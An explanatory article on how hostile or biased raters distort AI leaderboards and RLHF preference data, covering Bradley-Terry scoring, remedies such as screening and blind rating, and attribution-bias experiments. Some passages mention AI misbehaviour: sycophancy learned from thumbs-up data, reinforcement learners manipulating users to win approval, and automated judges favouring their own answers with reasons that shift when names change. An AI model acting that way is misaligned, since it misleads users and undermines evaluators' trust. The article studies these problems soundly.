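# Rater bias and manipulation in the scoring of AI assistant answers

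## How AI answers are scored and how a hostile rater moves the score

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly answer questions that have no answer key. A request for a cover letter or an explanation of a tax rule can get several decent replies, and a *rater* has to judge which is best. The rater can be a user, a paid worker or another AI model. Developers and outside organisations collect these ratings in very large numbers and use them to rank assistants and train new ones.

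All of this assumes that raters are judging the answer. Some raters instead mark an answer down, whatever its quality, because they dislike the company behind the assistant or AI in general, or because they want a competitor to come out ahead. A person or program that does this is a *hostile rater*. How much harm a hostile rater can do depends on the form of the rating and on how the ratings are combined into one score.

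### Forms of rating

The simplest form of rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or in some products an emoji, under a single answer. The user judges that answer alone and knows which assistant wrote it. A thumbs-down is the most basic kind of *negative rating*, a term for any explicit mark of disapproval.

In a *pairwise vote*, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the public voting website that made this form popular. They chose pairwise votes because they saw no way to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Voters who cannot choose may press "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the names of the two models only after the vote, which is called *blind rating*. Later platforms have copied this. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang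 and colleagues, 2026) hides the names when users compare two complete data analyses, and also shuffles the positions of the analyses. A vote against one answer counts as a vote for the other, which suits a rater who wants to help a rival.

Graded marks are the third common form of scoring. Paid raters score answers on a scale, following written instructions, and more and more often a language model does this instead, as an *automated judge*. Automated judges are cheap, but their choices differ from those of users. Sun and colleagues had three of them vote on 500 pairs of analyses that users had already judged. The users chose the analysis with more figures 13% more often than the judges did on average. The judges tended to choose analyses with more tool calls and more generated files, and their explanations focused on validation and numerical consistency.

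### From votes to a score

To turn pairwise votes into a ranking, most platforms use the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each competitor *i* a single number, its strength θᵢ, and assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning. A computer then searches for the strengths that would make the observed votes most likely. With only two models, the fitted chance of winning equals the observed share of wins. With many models, the fit is a compromise across all the pairs, so a false vote against one model can shift the standing of others that were not in that comparison.

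Raw strengths are hard to read, so platforms convert them to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess. *ArtifactArena* (2026) gives the usual conversion:

R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × θ

On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and the 1000 is a convention.

Chatbot Arena at first used the chess method, which adjusts both ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. Arena, the company that grew out of the project, explains that it switched to Bradley-Terry because a chess player's form changes while most models stay fixed, and because it has the whole history of votes. It counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Under Bradley-Terry the order of the votes makes no difference, so a burst of hostile votes has no more effect if it comes late.

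Small score gaps matter on these tables. In a sample ranking that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's leaderboards, fewer than 63 points separate the first model from the tenth, and about 37 separate the second from the tenth.

Scores are also used in training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on sample answers. Raters then compare pairs of its outputs, and the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores goes into the same formula as the difference between two strengths. Finally, the developers adjust the assistant to write answers with high predicted scores, with a penalty for moving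 too far from its starting point. A two-to-three split between raters therefore enters training as a reward difference of 0.41, equivalent to 70 Elo points. Developers who train on distorted scores adjust the assistant toward them, whereas a distorted leaderboard score misdescribes a model that is already finished. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that biases in the ratings pass easily into the final model.

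The basic Bradley-Terry calculation counts each vote equally, regardless of who cast it or why. Other scoring rules exist, such as *bridging scores*, which are high only when raters who usually disagree both approve. But most scores in use come from counting votes equally, and a vote can go wrong in four different ways.

### Error, taste, bias and manipulation

*Random error* comes from raters' mistakes, such as misclicks, careless votes made out of boredom, and false claims that go unnoticed. Chiang and colleagues tried to measure it by giving graduate students a sample of answer pairs that the crowd had already judged. The students saw no model names and spent three to five minutes on each pair, checking facts with a search engine. The crowd agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time on one set of pairs and 90% on the other.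 The researchers attributed the crowd's lower agreement mostly to voters overlooking factual errors. Such mistakes pull results towards an even split. For example, the crowd gave GPT-4-Turbo 81% of its votes against the much weaker Llama-2-13b, while the two experts gave it 87% and 89%.

Raters can disagree without anyone making a mistake when they have an *honest difference of taste*, as when one user wants a detailed answer and another finds it long-winded. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore lists this ambiguity separately from noise in the labels. Such disagreement can be very large. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) recruited four computer science students who cared about the subject, gave them unlimited time and asked them to compare essays on questions such as how to improve education. On a scale where 0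 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the students scored between −12 and 27, depending on the models and on the quality they were judging. Zhao and colleagues argue that such votes still carry information, since an even split suggests that the two models are about equally good at that kind of task. However, a bored voter and a thoughtful dissenter look the same in the records, and a hostile voter can avoid standing out from them by picking questions with no clear answer.

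Raters' tastes can also be skewed in one direction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions that reward models are known to favour longer answers, and suggests that human raters may too. Such a bias changes which answers win, but it helps anyone who writes at length.

A rater shows *bias against the rated party* when the name on an answer affects their judgement of it, perhaps without their noticing. Researchers can test for this by showing people the same text under different names. A change in the score is then called *attribution bias*. Outside the laboratory, the clearest recent case comes from app stores. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon that would in effect replace Anthropic's Claude with ChatGPT in classified settings, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of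 War* (Lee, 2026) found that one-star reviews of the ChatGPT app in the US rose by 775% in a day, while five-star reviews fell by half over the same weekend. By 2 March, there were more than 5,000 one-star reviews a day. The answers probably hadn't got that much worse overnight. However, these were reviews of an app, and the people who left them may consider the company's conduct a fair thing to review. It is unknown whether they would also have given a thumbs-down to a good answer.

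*Deliberate manipulation* occurs when a rater knowingly casts a vote that does not reflect the answer in order to move the score. One person can do this alone. In *coordinated rating*, several accounts follow a shared plan, so their votes are not independent. Zhao and colleagues sort bad votes into apathetic, adversarial and arbitrary, which correspond to random error, manipulation and taste. They have no separate category for bias against an answer's author, which is reasonable for a website that hides the authors' names.

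Bias and manipulation differ in the rater's intent, which a vote does not record. A customer who gives one star to punish a company probably falls somewhere between the two. The effect on the score depends not on intent but on whether the rating errors go in both directions or only one.

### What one voter in ten can do

Suppose sincere voters prefer model A's answers to model B's 60% of the time. Model A's odds of winning a sincere vote are then 60 to 40, which gives it a lead of 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 Elo points.

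If 10% of the voters press a button at random, half of their votes still go to A. A's share becomes 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%, and its lead falls to about 63 points. If the same 10% always vote against A instead, its share becomes 0.9 × 60% = 54%, and its lead falls to about 28 points.

| Who votes | A's share of votes | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere voters only | 60% | 70 |
| 10% vote at random | 59% | 63 |
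| 10% always vote against A | 54% | 28 |
| One in six always votes against A | 50% | 0 |

So the hostile tenth lowers A's score by 42 points, six times as much as the careless tenth does and more than the gap between second and tenth place in LMArena's sample ranking. No number of random voters could put A behind on average, because they only pull its share of the vote towards 50%. Hostile voters erase A's lead once they make up one in six voters. If sincere voters prefer A only 52% of the time, just under 4% of all voters is enough. The calculation assumes that hostile voters always know which answer is A's, which blind rating is meant to prevent.

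More votes help against one of these problems and not the other. Random error makes a small sample jump about. After 100 votes with the hostile tenth present, A's measured share could easily be anything from 44% to 64%, and nobody could tell that something was wrong. After 10,000 votes the range has shrunk to between 53% and 55%, or a lead of 21 to 35 points. The scatter has gone, because independent mistakes in opposite directions cancel. The hostile votes all point the same way and have nothing to cancel against. The larger sample has produced a confident estimate of the wrong number, and the true lead of 70 is now far outside the margin of error. (Random voters leave a trace of their own in a large sample, the missing percentage point between 59% and 60%, but it shrinks A's lead without reversing it.)

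In an experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of 55,000 real votes on 64 models with random votes. Of the three models they tracked, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. The three together appeared in less than a tenth of the votes, so each rank was based on a fairly small sample, and more votes would have made the ranks more stable. Each time the researchers instead cast that 10% in favour of one of the three, that model rose.

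Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a formula for bias in one direction. If a fraction *f* of the ratings comes from raters whose chance of preferring an answer has shifted by δ, the overall share shifts by *f* × δ, regardless of the number of ratings. They had in mind raters worn down by distressing work, a hypothesis they have not yet tested, but the formula holds for any shared bias. In the example above, *f* is 0.1 and δ is −0.6, because the hostile voters' support for A fell from 60% to zero, so A's overall share falls by six points. It would fall by the same amount if three voters in ten had a milder prejudice and chose A 40% of the time instead of 60% (0.3 × −0.2). A widespread mild dislike can therefore lower A's share as much as a few hostile voters can, and no single voter with that mild dislike would look suspicious.

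Coordination is also a problem because the usual margin of error assumes independent votes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If opinions within each group are even slightly correlated, at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. If each group votes as one, they provide only as much as five. A platform that counts them as 1,000 independent raters will publish a margin of error that is much too narrow.

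Errors in ordinary rating data may not divide cleanly into random and one-sided, so careless raters' errors may not cancel out even in a large pool. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent raters' errors leaned in a particular direction in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average marks by more than 13 points out of 100. These were judgements about values, on which people may have no settled opinion, and this may be less of a problem for questions with checkable answers.

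### Who rates at all

The discussion so far has taken the share of hostile voters as given, but in a product with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, that share depends heavily on who votes, and very few users do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, rated about 0.6% of turns and left a rating in about 2% of conversations. Public voting sites have a broader but unusual group of voters. Chatbot Arena had about 90,000 voters by January 2024, compared with more than a million visitors, and Chiang and colleagues expected its users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

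The few users who respond are also self-selected, not a random sample. This is true of any voluntary survey, including the software surveys behind *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026). In those surveys, few respondents wrote a comment, and many who gave high ratings still left a negative one, so a high share of complaints did not reliably indicate a bad product.

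When so few people rate, a small group with a strong motive to rate can move the score a lot. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations, ordinary users rate 2% of theirs, and three quarters of those ratings are thumbs-up. Another 1% of the conversations belong to people who detest the maker and press thumbs-down every time. Ordinary users then supply 19,800 ratings and hostile users 10,000. The hostile ratings make up a third of the total and lower approval from 75% to 50%. If ordinary users rated 10% of their conversations, the same hostile group would lower approval only to 68%.

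## Five views on hostile raters

A few people who always rate answers can outweigh a larger group that rarely does. One remedy is to get more people to rate answers. Others are to discard the complaints, vet the raters, redesign the rating system or stop using human ratings. Most people who defend these remedies were concerned mainly with careless raters, slow raters or flattery, and their arguments vary in how well they apply to hostile raters.

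### Keep voting open

Arena's *FAQ* says that anyone can vote as often as they like, and promises that more votes will make the leaderboard more reliable. One-sided votes do not cancel out, so this promise fails if hostile voters are a constant share of the crowd. It holds up much better if their number is fixed. In the earlier example, a hostile tenth of the voters cut model A's lead from 70 points to 28. If that tenth cast 1,000 of 10,000 votes, and the site then grows to 100,000 votes with no more hostile ones, the lead recovers to about 66. Growth can therefore dilute the votes of a small hostile group, but not a general dislike of the company, because new voters are just as likely to share it.

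Arena made a related argument in 2025, when critics objected that a company could test many private versions of a model and publish the one with the luckiest score. Arena replied that the advantage soon fades because new users keep voting. This is a good answer about luck, which doesn't persist, and a reasonable one about a hostile campaign that has ended. It doesn't address raters with a lasting grudge, who would keep casting biased votes.

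The other part of the case concerns who ought to judge. Arena wants evaluations to reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion", and any vetting changes who gets to vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study of attacks on such sites, accepts that there is a real trade-off. A known panel gives the organiser control over the raters' qualifications and incentives, but its verdicts may not carry over to ordinary use. Openness also lets outsiders look for trouble. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), anyone can audit the leaderboard, since the company publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data. (A fraction may not be enough to find a careful group of hostile voters.)

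People who want to keep negative ratings add that complaints show developers where answers fail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That "usually" probably holds for a popular product in a quiet month, but it is less safe to assume for a company in a political fight.

Surge AI, a data-labelling firm with a commercial interest in the question, rejects open voting. It argues that unpaid volunteers have no reason to be careful, that nobody removes them for voting badly, and that no later correction can repair the data. It objects mainly to voters' haste and their weakness for showy formatting, and says little about malice. But the argument that ordinary votes dilute hostile ones depends on the ordinary votes being good, which Surge AI denies.

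### Use praise only, or no user votes at all

If the only button is a heart, users who detest the company can't give a negative rating. They can stay silent, but so does nearly everyone else. In the earlier example of an assistant with a million conversations, hostile users pressed thumbs-down in 1% of them and cut approval from 75% to 50%. If the developer instead counts thumbs-up per conversation, the same users lower the rate only from 1.5% to 1.485% by staying silent.

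Meta has trained a model in roughly this way, though hostile users were only part of the reason. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people leave in Meta's chatbot. They describe user feedback as sparse and occasionally adversarial, and they looked for a signal that had one clear meaning, was common enough to train on, and correlated with users returning. A heart nearly always means approval. A thumbs-down might mean that the answer was wrong, slow, or true but unwelcome, that the user dislikes Meta, or that the assistant correctly refused the user's dangerous request.

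Training on praise does not solve that last problem. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model also sometimes marked down valid refusals, because people rarely send a heart to an assistant that has just refused their request. They relied on two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, trained on the judgements of paid annotators, so disapproval still entered the training through people Meta had chosen. Anyone who wants to train on praise needs a second source of judgements like this.

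They also depend on hostile users not thinking to praise bad answers. If the 10,000 hostile ratings in the example were hearts on the assistant's worst replies, they would make up two fifths of all the hearts.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, worried instead that praise is the risky part of feedback, even when it is sincere. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please, and said the training had included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Lowe responded that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", and doubted that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. The obvious way is flattery, because a user who enjoys it presses thumbs-up in good faith and there is no hostile rater to find. OpenAI itself says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. If Lowe is right, a developer who discards thumbs-down ratings but keeps thumbs-up ratings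 is keeping the riskier data.

Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, would keep user signals out of the reward altogether. Models trained with reinforcement learning tend to find shortcuts to the reward. Shear argues that shortcuts to solving mathematics problems produce some bad answers and little harm, but that the shortcut to users' approval is to manipulate them. His advice would exclude hostile raters as a side effect, but someone would still have to decide what a good answer is. Han and colleagues turned to users because annotators who follow written guidelines may not want what ordinary people want.

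### Screen the voters

People who would rather keep every kind of vote, including thumbs-down, point out that several strange votes from one rater are much stronger evidence of hostility than a single one. Suppose an honest rater disagrees with the majority 25% of the time and a hostile one 80% of the time. The hostile rater is then about three times as likely as the honest one to disagree on a single rating, but nearly 800 times as likely to disagree on exactly eight out of ten.

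Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) made an early version of this argument for chatbots in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They reasoned that hostile users offend repeatedly, so a developer should judge the user rather than the single rating. Their methods compare each person's labels with the predictions of a model trained on other parts of the data, and discard some or all of the labels from people who disagree with those predictions too often. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which describes a public chatbot that Meta wanted to improve through conversation, also gives less weight to feedback from malicious users. Public leaderboards have also adopted the idea. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) mentions a filter that removes the votes of people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

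Screening can be worthwhile even if it misses some attackers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concedes that an attacker with enough money could hire real people to vote, and that stopping this would be almost impossible. It considers a ranking safe enough if manipulating it costs more than the attacker would gain. Requiring a login makes each account harder to obtain, and limiting votes per account means an attacker needs more accounts.

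These methods assume that hostile raters vote often enough under one identity to leave a record, that most other raters are honest, because the majority supplies the standard, and that disagreement is a sign of malice. The last assumption is the weakest. Ju and colleagues were sorting messages into safe and unsafe, where a label can be plainly wrong. But when raters judge essays, someone who honestly finds a popular model's writing long-winded disagrees with the majority as steadily as a saboteur does. Even in the safety task, the methods did badly against users who submitted only difficult unsafe messages and marked them all as safe.

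*Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) proposes keeping the hostile raters and estimating each one's habits instead. A rater who reliably calls safe messages unsafe, and unsafe ones safe, is as informative as an honest rater once the developer knows to reverse the labels. The method copes less well with random labels, which have no pattern to reverse, so a lazy rater does more harm than a consistently hostile one. It is unclear how well this would work for assistants. A person with a grudge against one company may vote sincerely on all the others, and the developer would then have to estimate habits for each pairing of rater and company, from far fewer votes.

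### Change the procedure and leave the voters alone

Screening requires someone to decide who is malicious. Some designers prefer to treat all voters alike and set up the vote so that malicious voters can do less harm.

The simplest arrangement is blind rating, which Arena uses "to ensure fairness and eliminate potential bias". Its ranking excludes votes that people cast after seeing the models' names. The large advantage over screening is that hiding the names keeps a mild prejudice spread over thousands of people, which no filter will find, from affecting their votes. But blind rating relies on voters being unable to recognise a model from its answer, and research on leaderboard attacks has shown that a determined voter often can. It is also hard to apply inside a company's own product, where users know whose assistant they have opened.

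Another approach is to let people see whatever they like and discount one-sided votes when adding up the score. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system on X in which users attach context to misleading posts. Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on Community Notes, defend its bridging score in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Under this score, a note appears only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. A group that votes down everything from the other side does limited damage because the calculation attributes those votes to the group's viewpoint, without anyone having to prove bad faith. Li and colleagues also want to train language models on such ratings to write notes that both sides accept.

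This would protect an AI assistant only if hostility followed a stable divide that shows up in past votes, with enough people on each side. Political hostility often follows such a divide, but dislike of an AI company may not. If nearly everybody dislikes the company, no opposing group can supply the missing approval. The rule also depends on the assumption that what both sides like is good. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that models trained for a high score might produce notes that are bland and inoffensive, or persuasive and false.

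A platform can also use its scoring formula to correct for a bias. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the company added two terms to its Bradley-Terry calculation in May 2026. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage that goes to models from the company whose model answered earlier in the conversation. Arena could do this because it records the position and the company for every vote, but it has no record of which voters hold a grudge.

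### Replace the human raters

Using a language model as the judge avoids human motives such as owning shares in a rival or being angry about a defence contract. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, a paper from Amazon's cloud division, credit language models with "rapid and reliable assessments" of other models' answers. For dealing with hostile raters, a better argument may be that a platform can rerun the judge with the answers swapped or the names removed and see whether the verdict changes. It can hardly ask an anonymous voter to do the same months later. If the judge turns out to be unfair, the platform can replace it and rescore the whole archive.

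The unfairness may be large when it occurs. In the earlier example, the hostile tenth of voters had to vote against A every time to lower its share by six points. A single automated judge casts every vote, so a bias of only six points against A does the same harm, and rerunning the judge mostly reproduces that bias.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn in particular about self-preference, in which an automated judge scores its own answers too generously. The judge's maker is often one of the competitors. Arena (2026) found that AI judges choose their own answers more often than human voters do, and treats this as a fault. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) partly defend the judges, arguing that a strong model often writes the better answer, so a fair judge in its position would often pick itself. They also found cases where self-preference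 was harmful. The difference between AI judges and human voters shows bias only if the humans were right, which is hard to assume if the reason for using automated judges was that the human votes were untrustworthy.

This view therefore works only if the judge's errors do not depend on whose answer it is reading, or if somebody has at least measured and removed those errors. People must also accept the result, and they might not accept it from an automated judge, even a perfectly fair one. Li and colleagues think the public trusts Community Notes because humans do the judging, so they would let language models write notes but leave all the rating to humans.

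### Mixed positions

Hardly any organisation holds only one of these views. Arena leaves voting open, hides the models' names, filters out anomalous voters and adjusts its formula. It objects that AI judges favour their own answers, but it uses one to decide whether an agent's mistake caused a command to fail. Its ranking of agents draws on behaviour such as retries and file downloads as well as on disapproval. In 2025 OpenAI described its training as combining many reward signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta's teams have differed in emphasis. The 2022 researchers wanted to remove hostile users' labels, whereas Han and colleagues left adversarial examples in their data and relied on the safety model to limit the damage.

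These mixtures make the views look more compatible than they are. They part on five points, all of them at least partly matters of fact:

1. Do raters punish the source? If the name on an answer hardly changes its score, hiding the name does little except hinder deliberate saboteurs, and a company can take the thumbs-down in its own app more or less at face value.
2. How few votes do damage? Open voting can survive hostile groups that are small beside the honest crowd. It is in trouble if a few hundred or a few thousand votes can reorder the top of a large ranking.
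3. What do negative ratings add? Defenders of the thumbs-down think that it finds failures which praise and paid raters miss. Those who would drop it think that most of what it adds is noise, spite and annoyance at correct refusals. Lowe's objection makes this harder to settle, since the thumbs-up may be worse.
4. Can a scoring rule replace screening? A bridging score spares the platform from judging anyone's motives, provided that hostile raters do not learn to pass for members of both camps.
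5. Can anyone tell malice from dissent? Screening depends on it. If the two look alike in the records, a stricter filter removes more honest critics along with the hostile raters, and the score rises for the wrong reason.

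## Whether raters mark an answer down because of who wrote it

Hiding an author's name is useful only if the name affects the rating. Researchers have tested this many times by putting different names on the same text. People tend to give a slightly lower mark when they think an AI wrote it, and some automated judges react more strongly than people do. Most experiments compare an AI author with a human one. Few compare one AI company with another, although a bias between companies is what would change a ranking of assistants.

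### The clean test

In a controlled test of attribution bias, raters read the same text with randomly assigned author names. If the average marks for each name differ by more than chance would explain, the name must be the cause.

Comparing honestly labelled texts by different authors cannot show this, because the texts differ as well as the names. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, ran an experiment that shows how misleading such a comparison can be. They took 65 patients' questions from an online forum, each with one reply from a doctor and one from ChatGPT. They then asked 1,454 Americans to rate a single reply each, after telling them, truthfully or not, that a doctor or a chatbot had written it. These were the average marks for quality, out of 5:

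| | Rater told "doctor" | Rater told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Doctors' replies | 3.22 | 3.10 |

Raters gave the same replies lower scores when they were labelled as a chatbot's, by 0.25 for ChatGPT's replies and 0.12 for the doctors'. The scores under truthful labels don't reveal this bias on their own, since ChatGPT averaged 3.94 and the doctors 3.22. ChatGPT scored higher despite its label because people preferred what it had written.

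A company with poor ratings can just as easily make the opposite mistake and blame prejudice when its answers are worse. Ratings of answers labelled with their true source cannot show whether prejudice or quality caused the low scores.

### People rating advice

Of the material studied in this research, advice is the most similar to an ordinary assistant's answer. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, changing the actual author changed the quality mark about five times as much as changing the label. The label mattered more for trust, which fell by 0.36 for both kinds of reply. These figures may be slightly off, because the researchers started with 2,484 people and excluded everyone who failed a check, such as recalling the stated author. That left 978 people who had seen the doctor label and only 476 who had seen the chatbot label. If the excluded people would have rated differently, the two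 groups are no longer a purely random split.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an effect of similar size. About 1,050 people rated medical advice labeled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". The AI label lowered ratings of reliability by 0.28 standard deviations and ratings of empathy by 0.27, which researchers usually call small effects, but it did not change how easy people found the advice to understand. Advice labeled "human + AI" was rated no better than advice labeled "AI".

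Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found even less evidence of a penalty for AI authorship. They asked 641 people to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up, some written by GPT-4 and some by people. GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 out of 5 when raters thought a human had written it, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 with an AI label. Scores for human advice followed the same order. The differences were not statistically significant, and a second experiment with 500 people also gave only limited evidence of a penalty. However, the researchers had chosen the most human-sounding advice from each source, so some participants may not have believed the AI label.

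The penalty seems to appear more reliably when the answer offers emotional support. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports that across nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, 6,282 participants found identical AI replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had sent them. Labels seem to matter most for qualities that a reader has to infer about the author, such as care or reliability, and least for those visible on the page, such as clarity. If so, the author's name affects a general thumbs-down rating more than the response to a specific question about clarity.

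All of these experiments compared an AI with a human, but a leaderboard of assistants contains only AI models. A general dislike of AI lowers every model's scores by about the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between competitors. It would still lower the share of thumbs-up in each company's own product. To change the ranking, raters would have to dislike one company more than the others, and none of these experiments showed people the same answer under the names of two AI companies. The flood of one-star reviews for ChatGPT after its Pentagon deal suggests that such dislike can be strong, but doesn't show how much a company's name would lower the rating of a good answer. A company could measure this fairly cheaply by showing random users the same answer under its own name and a rival's.

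### People rating news and fiction

Three of the other experiments with people used the name of a real AI system, although none of them compared it with a rival's.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) had the most representative sample, 3,861 British adults. Everyone read a news article about universal basic income, and half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it. The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which suggests that unfamiliarity was part of the cause. The survey took place in mid-2024, when many British people had never heard of ChatGPT, so the penalty may have changed since then.

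Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, detected no average penalty for short fiction credited to Claude. They gave each of 254 Americans one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude. The average mark out of 7 was 4.72 under a human writer's name, 4.52 under Claude's name and 4.37 with no name. Differences of this size could easily be chance, and the experiment had too few participants to rule out a small penalty. Participants did notice the label, since they guessed that the story had taken the human writer about two and a half hours and Claude six minutes.

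Todasco and Cesare asked participants how positive they felt about AI. For each standard deviation of extra warmth, willingness to recommend the story rose by 1.17 points under Claude's name and by only 0.39 under the human name. So with each standard deviation of dislike, the story's score under Claude's name fell by nearly 0.8 points relative to its score under the human name. People who disliked AI preferred the story under the human name, while people who liked AI showed no such preference. Even when the average shows no harm from an AI's name, then, some raters may be marking AI down a good deal. Those raters may supply a much larger share of the ratings when a thumbs-down button is optional than in an experiment, where everyone has to rate.

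Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, found that the author's name had a large effect on judgments of literary style. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same story in 99 styles, and asked GPT-4 to write its own versions of 30 of them. Their 556 participants compared Queneau's passages with GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney slang. Without names, they chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. With the true names, the share fell to 47.8%. When the researchers swapped the names, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be Queneau's, the share rose to 61.5%.

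The researchers measure attribution bias as the difference between the last two figures, 13.7 percentage points, which is the effect of swapping both names at once. Showing the true names instead of hiding them, as a website might, lowered GPT-4's score by 7.5 percentage points. On the Elo scale, GPT-4 went from 37 points ahead to 15 behind. That 52-point drop is larger than the gap between second and tenth place in LMArena's sample ranking.

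Some of this may be respect for Queneau. The label named him and his translator, and raters might also prefer a famous author to an unknown human. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels, but only on AI models. The test also concerns literary style, where readers have little besides the name to go on. One of the 30 tasks had a rule that anyone could check, a ban on the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke it nine times. The false human label didn't help GPT-4 on this task. Six of 33 people chose its version under Queneau's name, compared with 12 of 31 under its own. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a name influences raters less when they can verify the answer.

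### Automated judges told who wrote the text

Haverals and Martin gave the same literary task to 13 AI models, and the names on the passages affected the models' choices much more than people's. With no names, the models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time with the true names and 64.1% with the names swapped, a difference of 34.3 points. All 13 models showed a larger bias than the human average. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" gave much the same result, so Queneau's fame can't be the main explanation for the models' bias. In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the difference was 25.8 points.

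The models also had to explain their choices, and the explanations often changed when the names were swapped. Across 5,846 pairs of explanations, the model switched to the other passage 32.5% of the time. One model praised Queneau's invented words in the science-fiction passage when it carried his name and called them excessive when it carried GPT-4's. Arguments about following the rules of a style switched to supporting the other passage in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. Unlike people, the models did not apply the ban on the letter "e" consistently. They chose GPT-4's faulty version 29% of the time under its own name and 64% of the time under the human name. A judge's written reasons are therefore poor evidence that it has ignored the author.

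Haverals and Martin suspect that the models learned this bias from human writing and from the human preferences used to train them. If they are right, replacing human raters with automated judges may not remove the bias.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found much smaller effects. He gave four of his own unpublished texts to judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked them to mark the writing out of 10. Only the filename varied, such as "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_ChatGPT". Over nearly 11,000 marks, an AI name lowered the average by 0.09 points with OpenAI's judge and 0.20 with Google's, and raised it by 0.12 with Anthropic's. On 90 texts written by AI models, all three judges gave marks 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under human ones.

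The results differ from those of the literary experiment partly because of the form of the rating. Popov's judges marked one text at a time, while Haverals and Martin's judges had to choose between two passages that they otherwise picked about equally often. When two texts are that close, a bias that looks trivial on a ten-point scale can decide many votes. OpenAI's judge, for instance, was very consistent, with most repeat marks within about 0.3 points of the average. By a rough calculation, if it marked two equally good texts and took 0.1 points off one because of the name, the other would win about two times in three.

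On some texts, the effect was much larger than the average. Anthropic's judge gave Popov's sample exam answer 0.75 points more under Claude's name than under a rival's, and gave his book extract 0.56 points less. A platform that tests its judge on a handful of documents could easily conclude that the judge favours its own brand, or that it marks its own brand down, depending on which documents the platform picked.

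Ratings can also depend on what the judge is told about the AI's role. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and changed only the section disclosing AI use. Six AI reviewers then rated the papers from 0 to 10. Statements that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research made no significant difference. A statement that AI had done all the work lowered every reviewer's average rating, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments led three of the six reviewers to give significantly lower ratings.

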